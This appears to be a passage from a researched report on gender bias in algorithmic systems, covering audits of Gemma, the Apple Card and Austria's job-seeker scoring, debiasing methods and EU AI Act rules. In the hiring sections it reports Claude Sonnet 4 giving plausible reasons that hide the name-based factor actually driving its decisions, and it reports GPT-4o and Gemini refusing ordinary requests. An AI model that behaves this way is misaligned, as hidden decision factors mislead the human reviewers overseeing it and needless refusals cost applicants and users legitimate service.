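In one pair of summaries, Gemma described an 84-year-old man as having a complex medical history, poor mobility and no care package. When the same notes were about a woman, it described her as independent despite her limitations and able to look after herself.

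Words such as "independent" would help a woman in a job application, but she could lose support if they appeared in a care assessment, because councils allocate care according to need. A model that consistently described women more favourably than men could therefore help them in hiring and harm them in social care, so testing it on one task is a poor guide to its effects in the other.

Google replied that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma, that the model was by then in its third generation, and that Google had never said it should be used for medical purposes. The reply is reasonable about Gemma, but a council can't learn from it whether the model it uses now has the same fault.

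Like a name-swap audit, the experiment is strong evidence that gender caused the differences in Gemma's summaries. It isn't evidence that any woman received less care, because Rickman did not observe social workers' decisions. Councils have also published little about which models they use, and these results would give a council using Llama 3 little reason to expect a gender gap.

### The Apple Card

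In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit. The couple filed joint tax returns, and her credit score was higher than his. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, then said he had received 10 times his own wife's limit.

Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, replied that it did not know applicants' gender when it made its decisions. This was not a complete defence, because a model can discriminate through other data that correlate with sex. But two couples are very weak evidence of discrimination. A husband and wife can also differ in income, debts and credit history, and couples in which the wife received the higher limit had less reason to complain.

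The New York State Department of Financial Services examined the bank's records and its data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York, which the complainants could not access. In March 2021 it reported that women and men with similar credit records had received similar results. It found no evidence of unlawful discrimination against women, either deliberate or through the effects of the bank's rules.

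The regulator also explained that spouses might receive such different limits because the bank assessed each applicant separately, although many people assumed that couples who shared their finances would get the same terms. Someone who had mostly used a card on a spouse's account could have a much thinner credit history than the spouse. The regulator did criticise the bank for poor customer service and for not explaining its decisions well, which had made the suspicion of bias worse.

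Women and men may still have had different average credit limits despite this finding. If more wives than husbands used a card on their spouse's account, a rule that gives higher limits to people with a long credit history of their own would give women lower limits on average. That outcome would be unequal but not necessarily unlawful.

### Austria's scores for job seekers

The Austrian public employment service (AMS) developed a system to predict how likely each unemployed person was to find work. After a pilot that began in late 2018, it planned to require its advisers to use the system from January 2021. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) includes an example of the calculation that shows how the system treated women.

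The calculation starts from 0.10 for a young Austrian man with no more than compulsory schooling, good health and steady past employment in the service sector, who lives in a district with a favourable labour market. It adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each characteristic that differs. The formula 1/(1 + e^−s) then converts the total, s, into the person's probability of working at least 90 days in the next seven months.

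Being a woman subtracts 0.14 and having care duties subtracts another 0.15, but the system counts care duties only for women. For people who otherwise match the starting profile, the results are:

| | Total | Chance of finding work |
|---|---|---|
| Man, with or without care duties | 0.10 | 52% |
| Woman without care duties | −0.04 | 49% |
| Woman with care duties | −0.19 | 45% |

Other deductions were much larger, such as 0.70 for being 50 or older and 0.67 for a health impairment. Still, a mother and a father with identical records would get different scores, which is close to a clear example of treating people differently because of their sex.

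It is harder to say whether a lower score was a disadvantage, because the system was meant to allocate help, not jobs. People with a short-term chance of finding work above 66% went into the high group, which needed little support. Those with less than a 25% chance of working at least 180 days in the next two years went into the low group. Everyone else went into the middle group, which the employment service planned to support the most.

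The deduction could therefore help a woman near the upper cutoff. Suppose the man in the starting profile came from another EU country, had completed an apprenticeship and worked in production. His total would be 0.71 and his chance 67%, which would put him in the high group. A woman with the same record and no care duties would have a total of 0.57 and a chance of 64%, so she would go into the middle group and qualify for more support.

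A deduction could instead push a woman near the lower cutoff into the low group. The published equation covers only short-term chances, so outsiders could not calculate how often this would happen. Accounts differ on what the low group would lose. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports from the court documents that this group could use 90–95% of the support measures but not expensive specialised training. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) states that the service would pass these people to outside providers and give them no support measures of its own.

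A spokeswoman for the employment service told Jungle World, a German weekly, that the algorithm "reflects the real situation on the labour market" (in translation). According to an essay on Verfassungsblog, the system's defenders believed that a service that ignores discrimination by employers cannot properly help the people who suffer from it. Critics replied that an algorithm that reproduces a discriminatory reality also discriminates. The defence is stronger at the upper cutoff, where falling below it brings more help, than at the lower one, where falling below it brings less.

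Achterhold and colleagues tested the model on records of young job seekers in Vienna. It misclassified more than 30% of them. Despite the deduction for being a woman, it tended to overestimate women's job prospects and wrongly put them in the high group, which was not a priority for support. This can happen because the deduction is relative to a man who is identical in every other respect, whereas real women and men also differ in education, occupation and work history. The results may not hold for older people or for the rest of Austria.

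The plan to concentrate support on the middle group had a further weakness, unrelated to sex. *Algorithmic Profiling*, an evaluation from the Austrian research institute WIFO, found no systematic evidence that support programmes worked less well for people with low predicted chances than for those with medium ones.

The court proceedings were about data protection. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned the system with effect from January 2021 because it believed no law allowed this kind of profiling. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020. Three years later the Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), set that judgment aside. It followed a new ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on credit scores and held that a score can count as an automated decision if it largely determines what happens to a person, even when a human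 formally decides. The lower court therefore had to examine how much the advisers relied on the scores.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the employment service, finding that advisers had the final say and could override the scores, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). Eurofound says the decision supports the system's "continued use", but VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the service had to delete everything connected with the system in 2020, losing almost all of a development worth about €2.5 million, and that its head does not intend to revive it. The ruling did not settle whether the deduction for women was sex discrimination.

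### What outsiders can prove

Outsiders can test some systems for bias more easily than others. Buolamwini and Gebru could show that face-analysis programs made more errors on women than on men because anyone could submit a photograph and the right answer was already known. The same method would not work for a credit limit, since nobody outside the bank knows what the right limit is.

Global Witness could see Facebook's totals for women and men, which proved that the outcome was unequal but did not explain why. Rickman could establish a cause by changing only the gender in the notes, but this required a model that a researcher could run. A customer who suspected the Apple Card of bias could not have used either method. Heinemeier Hansson could see only two credit limits, and obtaining the other applicants' data took a regulator with legal powers.

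With the published formula, anyone can calculate what the Austrian system would deduct from a woman's score. But Achterhold and colleagues needed job seekers' real records to find out whether the system's predictions were too high or too low for women, and the court needed evidence about training and office procedures to decide whether advisers followed the scores. Publishing the algorithm without the data or information about how people use it would not answer either question.

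The official findings also rest on different standards of proof. The Dutch institute ruled against Meta because the company had not shown that its algorithm was free of discrimination, while the New York regulator searched the bank's data and found no evidence of discrimination. Calling Facebook "biased" and the Apple Card "unbiased" based on these decisions would hide that difference. Requiring the company to disprove discrimination, as the Dutch institute did, makes more sense when only the company can explain a large gap, since otherwise it could win by keeping its data secret. That requirement would be harder to justify if the only evidence were the cases of two married couples.

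### How far the cases show harm to women

These cases can't show how common gender bias is, because they became known through complaints or through researchers looking for bias. It isn't universal, since Llama 3 treated women's and men's care notes alike, and Microsoft had nearly eliminated its errors about darker-skinned women by 2019.

The differences did not always favour men. Facebook kept some advertisements from women and others from men, and the Austrian deduction could bring a woman more support or less. The clearest disadvantages for women were in face analysis and in Gemma's summaries, but neither study followed the people affected to see what they lost. None of the five investigations showed that an algorithm had caused a particular woman to lose a job, a loan or care.

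Complaints are likely to miss much of the harm that these systems could do. A woman who never sees an advertisement for a mechanic's job does not know that she has missed it, and an older woman whose summary leaves out her poor mobility will probably never read the version that a man would have received. Only the companies and public bodies that run these systems have the records to look for such harm routinely.

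## Can gender bias be removed?

Developers can often reduce a gender bias once they have measured it, but removing all of it is much harder. Microsoft's face-analysis software was a fairly easy case because every photograph had a known right answer. Hiring tools and language models are harder cases. Their developers can change the training data, the training objective, the finished model or how people use its output.

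### Changing the training data

The simplest remedy is rebalancing, or collecting more examples of whatever the data lack. In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, engineers given representative data wrote less biased programs. *Queens are Powerful too* (2019) found that one collection of dialogues was considerably more biased than others, and used crowdworkers to add material to counter the imbalance.

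Reweighting makes some examples count more than others during training. In the earlier medical example, where 90% of the patients were men, counting each woman nine times would give both sexes equal weight. The model that misdiagnosed 5% of men and 25% of women would then have an average error of 15%, so training would instead select the model that misdiagnosed 8% of both.

Reweighting can also correct biased labels. In the earlier hiring example, managers hired 50% of 500 men and 30% of 500 equally qualified women. The developers could choose weights that give both sexes the overall hiring rate of 40%:

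| | Applicants | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women hired | 150 | 1.33 | 200 |
| Women rejected | 350 | 0.86 | 300 |
| Men hired | 250 | 0.80 | 200 |
| Men rejected | 250 | 1.20 | 300 |

After reweighting, the hobby that 90% of the women and 10% of the men mentioned is no longer correlated with who was hired, so the model predicts 40% for everyone. This removes the 12.8-point gap that remained after deleting the sex field. But the developers need to know each applicant's sex to calculate the weights ("What does European law now require?" covers when they may use such data). They also have to assume that the managers' preference was unjustified. If the men had been better qualified, the weights would hide a real difference.

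Counterfactual data augmentation adds a copy of each example with the gender swapped. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) bases this method on the idea that an unbiased model should give the same result for both versions. *It's All in the Name* (2019) describes the simplest form, in which a program swaps words from a list of 124 pairs, so "the woman cleaned the kitchen" gains the copy "the man cleaned the kitchen". A more careful version leaves sentences about named people unchanged, so that "Queen Elizabeth" does not become "King Elizabeth". It also uses grammar to decide whether "her" should become "his" or "him", so "her teacher was proud of her" becomes "his teacher was proud of him".

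Zhao and colleagues, who created the WinoBias test, also tried this remedy. They combined it with debiased word embeddings, which removed the bias with little loss of performance, according to the survey *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024).

Gender swapping has practical limits, however. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* points out that it roughly doubles the training data. Tokpo and Calders (2023) write in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* that swapping words from a list can produce ungrammatical sentences and misses any word not on the list. In languages such as German, changing the word for "doctor" from masculine to feminine also means changing its articles and adjectives. Training data for translation software needs the same swap in both languages. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation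 Problem* (2020) avoids this difficulty by having a translation model produce the swapped sentence in the second language.

Swapping names also leaves proxies in place. If the developers in the hiring example added a copy of every application with the name and sex swapped but the hobby unchanged, the gap would be 12.8 points, the same as if they had deleted the sex field.

### Adding a fairness penalty

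Developers can instead change the objective so that training penalises a gap between women and men as well as wrong predictions:

total penalty = prediction error + λ × (women's average score − men's average score)²

The number λ sets how much accuracy the developers will give up for a smaller gap. In the hiring example, if the prediction error is the average squared error, the gap falls from 12.8 points to 3.6 when λ is 1, and to 0.5 when λ is 10. The developers could penalise unequal true positive rates instead, but they have to choose between the measures of fairness because these usually conflict.

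Zhao and colleagues used a related method to train a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers. They changed the training objective so that information about gender would collect in the last number of each list, which other software could then ignore. Later tests showed that much of the gender information stayed in the other numbers.

### Subtracting a gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues edited a finished word embedding instead of training a new one. Their main method has three steps:

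1. Subtract the numbers for "he" from those for "she", do the same for nine similar pairs, and find the direction, g, that the ten differences mostly share. Scale g to a length of 1.
2. Remove this direction from each word, w, that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse". The new word is w′ = w − (w · g)g, rescaled to a length of 1. The product w · g, called the projection, measures how far the word leans towards "she" or "he".
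3. Adjust pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word is equally close to both.

For example, suppose an embedding has only two numbers per word, g is (1, 0) and "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8). The projection of "nurse" onto g is (0.6, 0), so subtracting it leaves (0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 1) after rescaling.

Crowdworkers judged 19% of the embedding's top 150 "she–he" analogies to be stereotypes before the edit and 6% afterwards. The edited embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse", and its scores on three standard tests of quality hardly changed.

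But Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that this method and the one by Zhao and colleagues mostly hid the bias. They took the words that originally leaned most strongly towards "she" or "he" and tested whether a program could still tell the two groups apart. In one test, it sorted 1,000 words into two clusters without being told which was which. In the other, it learned from 1,000 labelled words and classified 4,000 more. In both tests, guessing would be right about half the time.

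| | Clustering correct | Classification correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original embedding (Bolukbasi and colleagues) | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| After subtracting the gender direction | 92.5% | 88.9% |
| Ordinary embedding (for comparison with Zhao and colleagues) | 100% | 98.7% |
| After training with the changed objective | 85.6% | 96.5% |

This happens because the edit barely changes how close neutral words are to one another. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". A hiring program trained on past decisions could therefore learn to mark down a cluster of words that women tend to use. Gonen and Goldberg showed that gender information remains after the edit, but they did not test whether a hiring program would misuse it.

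### Why instructions fail

The easiest way to reduce bias in a language model is to tell it not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried four such instructions, one of which explicitly forbade both favouring and harming disadvantaged groups. In simple tests, where the models saw little more than a résumé, the instructions kept bias close to zero.

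Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The models began to favour women over men and Black candidates over white ones, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points. The gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial ones.

The researchers found no single cause. They suspected the diversity language on Meta's careers page, but deleting that language did not remove the bias. Having the models give reasons before answering removed the bias in one setting, but it returned when the researchers added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

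Part of the explanation may be that the simple tests were too easy to pass. The four open models in the study accepted 86% to 95% of candidates in the simple setting, which left little room for a gap. With realistic details, they accepted 40% to 83%.

In a study of Japanese hiring, Hoffstedde and colleagues compared telling models to ignore gender with removing names from résumés. They gave five models 60 résumés under 12 pairs of women's and men's names. Without any remedy, women scored 0.16 points higher than men on a scale of 1 to 10. When the researchers told the models to "completely disregard the candidate's name and gender", the gap was 0.14, which was not a significant reduction. With Llama 3.3, the gap grew slightly.

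Removing the names eliminated nearly all of women's advantage, which was almost inevitable because the two versions of each résumé differed only in the name. Removing names from real applications may achieve much less, as it did with the teachers' applications that Gaebler and colleagues used. It is still worth doing, since it takes little effort and prevents the name from directly affecting the evaluation.

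The software replaced each name with a marker for a private person, and GPT-4o unexpectedly refused to evaluate 42% of the résumés that contained the marker. An employer who did not check for refusals could lose applicants because of a fairness measure.

### Editing a language model's internal numbers

Karvonen and Marks had more success with a descendant of the method for word embeddings. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. The researchers ran the models on invented scenarios about women and men, averaged the activations for each sex, and used the difference to find a gender direction, u, in every layer. They then changed each activation, v, as the model read a résumé:

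v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here b is the midpoint between the average projections for women and men, so the edit gives every applicant the same neutral value along the gender direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues had set this value to zero, but doing that severely damaged two of the four open models.

The edit is meant to remove the information, whereas a model given an instruction still has the information and is told to ignore it. It reduced the racial and gender gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually to below 1. It also reduced racial bias when the only clue to race was membership of a historically Black college's alumni network. Karvonen and Marks did not run the equivalent test with women's colleges.

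Gonen and Goldberg's objection could still apply, since the edited activations may contain traces of gender in other directions. But Karvonen and Marks measured the models' decisions, which matter more to an applicant than whether a researcher could recover her sex from the activations. The résumés they used were all for IT jobs, so the models might still show bias on a different task.

The edit also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In the realistic setting, one model's overall acceptance rate rose from 54% to 67%, which seems too large an increase to come only from closing gaps of at most 12 points. An employer would have to check whether the model had also become worse at telling strong candidates from weak ones.

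Editing a model's internal numbers requires access to them. An employer has that access with an open model such as Gemma, but has to rely on the developer for GPT or Claude.

### Separate cutoffs and human review

A company can also leave the model unchanged and use a different cutoff for each sex. In the hiring example, interviewing the 500 highest scorers meant interviewing 450 men and 50 women. If the company instead interviewed the 250 highest scorers of each sex, it would interview all 50 women without the hobby, 200 of the 450 women with it, and 250 of the 450 men without it.

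This equalises the interview rates exactly, and in this example it does not lower the quality of the candidates interviewed because everyone is equally qualified. However, 200 men would, because of their sex, lose an interview to women with lower scores. That is hard to reconcile with a ban on direct discrimination, even if the scores were biased.

In 2021 the European Parliament asked for human review of decisions by public authorities, but a reviewer may simply follow the model. Wilson and colleagues (2025), cited in *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), reported that biased recommendations from language models change people's hiring decisions.

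The models' explanations may not help a reviewer either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when only the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. Its stated reasons never mentioned race or gender. In one case, it accepted Tamika Williams because her government experience would transfer to a technology company, and rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly because he lacked experience at one. Each explanation sounds reasonable on its own. A reviewer could more easily notice the bias if the software ran every application under both a woman's and a man's name and flagged those with different results.

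### What the remedies can cost

Whether reducing bias makes a model less accurate, as developers often say it does, depends on what accuracy is measured against. In the hiring example, the reweighted model is worse at predicting the managers' decisions because it no longer copies their preference for men, but it is no worse at identifying qualified applicants. The lower scores that Karvonen and Marks found on a general knowledge test are a real loss of accuracy, because the correct answers did not depend on anyone's prejudice.

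Removing gender can also remove facts that people need. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* gives an example in which automatic swapping turns "she has hot flashes because of menopause" into "he has hot flashes because of menopause". A medical model trained on many such sentences might learn less about how women's and men's symptoms differ. Bolukbasi and colleagues partly avoided this problem by exempting sex-specific words, and their edited embedding still paired ovarian cancer with prostate cancer. But someone has to decide which words to exempt, and sex differences in medicine also involve neutral words such as "dose" and "chest pain".

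In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that fairness research has neglected this problem. Of the 37 tests of bias in language models that they reviewed, 32 treated any difference between groups as unfair. A model could do well on those tests by ignoring group differences. In one example, Claude wrongly said that military fitness requirements were the same for women and men. They also found that prompting a model to correct its own bias could make it abandon a correct answer about a real difference.

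The best-known case of overcorrection is Google's Gemini chatbot. In February 2024, Google added a feature for generating pictures of people, but withdrew it within about three weeks after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, including racially diverse Nazis. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that the pictures often played down or left out white people. The controversy was therefore mainly about ethnicity, but the same mistake is possible with gender.

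Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players probably does not want them all to be of one ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google's aim was sensible for requests that leave the people unspecified, but its tuning treated requests about a particular time and place the same way.

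Language models may have overcorrected in hiring as well, although it is uncertain why they favour women. The tuned models that Wang, Shen and Thaler tested favoured women by about 13%, whereas human employers in earlier experiments favoured them by about 4%. If those figures are comparable, replacing employers with the models would increase unequal treatment.

### What developers report

Some developers publish bias tests in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, includes results from BBQ, the set of questions about stereotypes. It gives these figures for Mythos 5.1 and three other models:

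| | Correct when the text gives the answer | Correct when the answer is "unknown" | Bias score when the answer is "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 89.9% | 100% | 0.03% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82.1% | 100% | 0.02% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 84.1% | 99.9% | 0.10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.4% | 98.6% | 0.55% |

The bias scores are close to zero, as they must be for models that almost always answer "unknown" correctly. The models did much worse when the text gave the answer, and Sonnet 5 got more than a quarter of those questions wrong. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more likely to say that the answer could not be determined when the correct answer confirmed a stereotype, which looks like mild overcorrection.

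These figures are a poor measure of gender bias in particular, because Anthropic combines gender with age, race, disability and other attributes. The card's bias section includes no tests of hiring decisions or salary advice, where independent audits have found gaps in earlier Claude models. An employer who wants to know whether Mythos 5.1 treats women and men alike would have to run a separate test.

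### "No built-in bias" as an engineering target

Parliament's 2021 demand for AI with "no built-in bias" is a poor engineering target because nobody can show that a system has met it. Karvonen and Marks found large gaps in models that had passed simpler tests, and an auditor can't try every possible prompt.

Even for a single task, a test can only show that a bias is probably small. Suppose auditors swap the names on 1,000 applications and a model changes its answer in 5% of cases, equally often in each direction. The measured gap is zero, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. Testing 10,000 applications would reduce the margin to about 0.4 points, but no number of applications would reduce it to zero.

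The word "built-in" is also a problem. A biased result can come from the employer's cutoff or a description of the company's culture, neither of which the developer built into the model. A model also needs some built-in knowledge of sex differences to give good medical advice, and the same knowledge might influence a decision about a job.

A workable target would specify a task, a measure and a tolerance. For example, a regulator could require that swapping women's and men's names on applications changes an employer's interview rates by less than 1 percentage point, and that the employer repeat the test whenever the model changes. In the same resolution, Parliament asked for regular audits against "specified criteria", which is much closer to such a target than its slogan is.

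## What does European law now require?

European equality law already prohibits employers from rejecting women because of their sex, whether a recruiter or a computer program makes the decision. The AI Act also requires checks for bias in hiring tools and other sensitive systems before anyone uses them. Most of these requirements start only on 2 December 2027, because the EU postponed them in July 2026.

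### Which of Parliament's requests became law?

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems and are divided between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For a hiring tool, the provider is usually a software company and the deployer is an employer.

| What Parliament asked for | What the AI Act contains |
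|---|---|
| Treating education as a high-risk use | Yes |
| Broad training data and correction of bias | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| Human checks on decisions by public authorities | Yes, for high-risk systems, including those of private companies |
| Explanations of decisions by public authorities | Yes, for most high-risk systems, including those of private companies |
| Regular independent audits | Mostly not: providers of hiring and education tools assess themselves |
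| Training developers to find gender discrimination | Only a general duty to support staff's understanding of AI |
| Diverse development teams | Only in voluntary codes of conduct |
| Genderless images of robots | No |

Parliament's resolutions may not have caused these rules, since the Commission's proposal of April 2021 already listed education as high-risk a month before Parliament adopted its resolution on the subject. Parliament had a clearer effect when it negotiated the Act. In 2023 it proposed a fundamental rights impact assessment and a right to an explanation, which are now Articles 27 and 86. The European consumer organisation BEUC also takes some credit for the right to an explanation in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026).

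The Act requires providers to look for certain biases and take appropriate measures against them, and it is at least possible to check whether they have done so. It does not include the demand for "no built-in bias".

### Which systems are high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, worker management, credit scoring and several uses in education. *Employment*, the European Commission's page of official examples, includes a tool that ranks CVs for recruiters. The Commission notes that it could exclude "candidates of a certain gender". The tool is high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because they rely mainly on its scores.

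Software that places targeted job advertisements on social media is also high-risk, because it affects who finds out about a vacancy. In the Commission's example, advertisers choose the criteria, but the same reasoning seems to apply when Facebook itself decides which users see the advertisements, as it did in Global Witness's tests.

In schools and universities, the high-risk uses of AI are deciding admissions, evaluating learning, choosing a student's level and monitoring exams, as the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* explains.

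Some tools used in the same settings, such as programs that schedule interviews or check an applicant's professional licence, are exempt because they do not materially affect the decision. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people.

The list also leaves out tools that people use for themselves. A program that helps an applicant tailor a CV is not high-risk, and neither is one that recommends university courses to a pupil. These duties would therefore probably not apply to a chatbot that advises women to ask for lower salaries or steers girls away from engineering, or to a program that writes stories in which every nurse is a woman. Most representational harm is outside the high-risk rules, although the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks they pose to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination.

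The Commission was late in explaining where the boundaries are. Its guidelines on high-risk systems were still a draft in June 2026, according to *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026).

### Examining the data for bias

Article 10, the Act's main rule on bias, requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, have a negative impact on fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination prohibited by Union law. Providers must then take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" any biases they find (European Commission, *Article 10*).

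The data must also be relevant, represent the people concerned well enough and, "to the best extent possible", have no errors or gaps. The Commission's summary leaves out that qualification and says that datasets must be free of errors, a standard hardly any real dataset meets.

Article 10 also requires providers to set out their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". This less noticed requirement may be the most useful part of the article for hiring tools. A company that trains a model on the label "hired" would have to explain why past recruiters' decisions are a good measure of who can do the job. If Amazon's developers had written down what their résumé tool was supposed to find, they might have noticed the problem sooner.

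Article 10 of the AI Act does not state how large a difference between women and men is acceptable, or which measure of fairness to use. It also covers only data, but bias can also come from an employer's cutoff or from prices in an advertising auction. Article 9 partly fills that gap by requiring providers to identify and manage foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, whatever their source.

An employer who uses a general chatbot to rank CVs may take on all the duties of the chatbot's provider. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company can become the provider of a general-purpose system by turning it to a high-risk use. The original developer must then help with information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer who ignores that condition could be responsible for a model it knows very little about.

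### Human oversight and impact assessments

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and disregard or override their outputs. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under the Act, overseers should also be aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Awareness may not be enough, since in Karvonen and Marks's tests a model's stated reasons never revealed that race or gender had changed its decision.

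Some deployers must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The European Commission's *Article 27* limits this duty to:

- public bodies;
- private organisations that provide public services;
- companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 96*, a copy of the Act's explanatory text, lists education, healthcare, social services and housing as areas where private organisations in the second group might work. An ordinary private employer, such as a supermarket or a bank hiring staff, does not have to do an assessment. This is a large gap because much of the concern about gender bias is about hiring.

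The assessment must describe how and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, how people will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. The deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Article 27 does not require the deployer to publish them or to measure women's and men's selection rates.

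### The delay

The Union amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026. Its full text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), on a website that an American advocacy group runs. The new starting dates are:

| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
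| AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national governments, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Parliament had urged the Commission in November 2025 to enforce the Act fully. It approved the delay on 16 June 2026, according to a footnote in the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

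The delay may last longer for some systems. If a provider puts a hiring tool on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same, but private employers have no such deadline. Many of them will change tools before then, especially if the tools rely on language models that developers keep replacing.

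The Omnibus also weakened the duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" and now only have to support its development.

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, is now solely responsible for supervising most AI systems built into very large online platforms, and most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. This change could make enforcement stronger. The Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and impose fines. If Facebook's job advertising breaks the Act after 2027, the AI Office will deal with it rather than 27 national authorities.

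### Using sensitive data to find bias

A company can't compare how a system treats two groups without knowing who belongs to each. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Union's main privacy law, generally prohibits the use of certain sensitive data, known as special categories. The new Article 4a of the AI Act creates an exception for detecting and correcting bias. It replaces an exception that covered only providers of high-risk systems, and extends to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models.

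The company may process the data only when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must protect the data with strong security, control and record who has access, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. It must also record why it needed the data.

Sex is not one of the special categories listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 10*, which include ethnic origin, health, religion, trade-union membership, and "sex life or sexual orientation". A company therefore does not need Article 4a to record applicants' sex, though it still needs a lawful basis under the GDPR, such as a legitimate interest in checking for discrimination. Even before the Omnibus, the rules on special categories did not prevent the reweighting and selection-rate checks described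 earlier.

Article 4a matters more for combinations of characteristics. Buolamwini and Gebru found the highest error rates for darker-skinned women. Comparing only women with men, or only darker with lighter skin, would not have fully revealed this. An employer checking whether a hiring tool disadvantages women from an ethnic minority needs data on ethnicity, and therefore needs the exception in Article 4a.

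Even with permission to use the data, a company may have too little of it to detect bias. Suppose 30 women from an ethnic minority apply to a company and its tool selects 12 of them, or 40%. The margin of error is about 18 percentage points, so the company could not tell a fairly serious bias from chance. Employers could get a more precise estimate by pooling their records, but Article 4a forbids giving other parties access to the data. The tool's provider may face the same difficulty, since its customers hold most of the applications.

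### The ban on sexual deepfake tools

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has also prohibited certain AI tools that produce sexual images, video or audio of real people without their consent. The Omnibus describes such material as sexual violence "in particular" against women. This harm differs from that of a biased hiring score, because a program that generated nude images of women and men equally well would be no more acceptable.

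The ban covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or depicts the person in sexually explicit activities. A separate ban covers child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rules in either of two situations:

- It markets a system for the purpose of making such material.
- It markets a system from which people can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain such material without significant technical changes, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

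The second rule applies to general image generators as well as "nudification" apps. A provider can comply by combining measures such as filters, trained refusals and a way to report misuse, and these safeguards need not be perfect. The ban on intimate material does not cover cartoons, images made with the person's consent, or edits that do not make an existing image more revealing.

The ban on use applies only to a "deployer" who sets out to create the material. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition of that word, which excludes personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate at home therefore seems to fall outside the AI Act. National criminal law may still apply. Under a 2024 directive, every Member State must by June 2027 make it a crime to create such images and share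 them publicly, when this is likely to cause serious harm.

### What equality law already requires

The delays do not affect Directive 2006/54/EC, which bans sex discrimination at work. An employer who uses a discriminatory hiring tool is already responsible for the result, regardless of whether the tool is high-risk, who built it, or whether the employer knew about the bias.

The directive also makes discrimination easier to prove. Normally the person who brings a claim has to prove it. Under Article 19, a woman who believes an employer discriminated against her must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The employer must then prove that there was none. The Dutch equality body reasoned this way when it ruled against Meta.

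Establishing those first facts is the hard part. In the case behind *Meister* (2012), a German company twice rejected Galina Meister, a software developer, without an interview. She suspected discrimination based on sex, age and ethnic origin and wanted to know whom the company had hired. The Court of Justice held that EU law did not entitle her to that information, but added that a national court may count a company's refusal to disclose anything as one of the facts that suggest discrimination.

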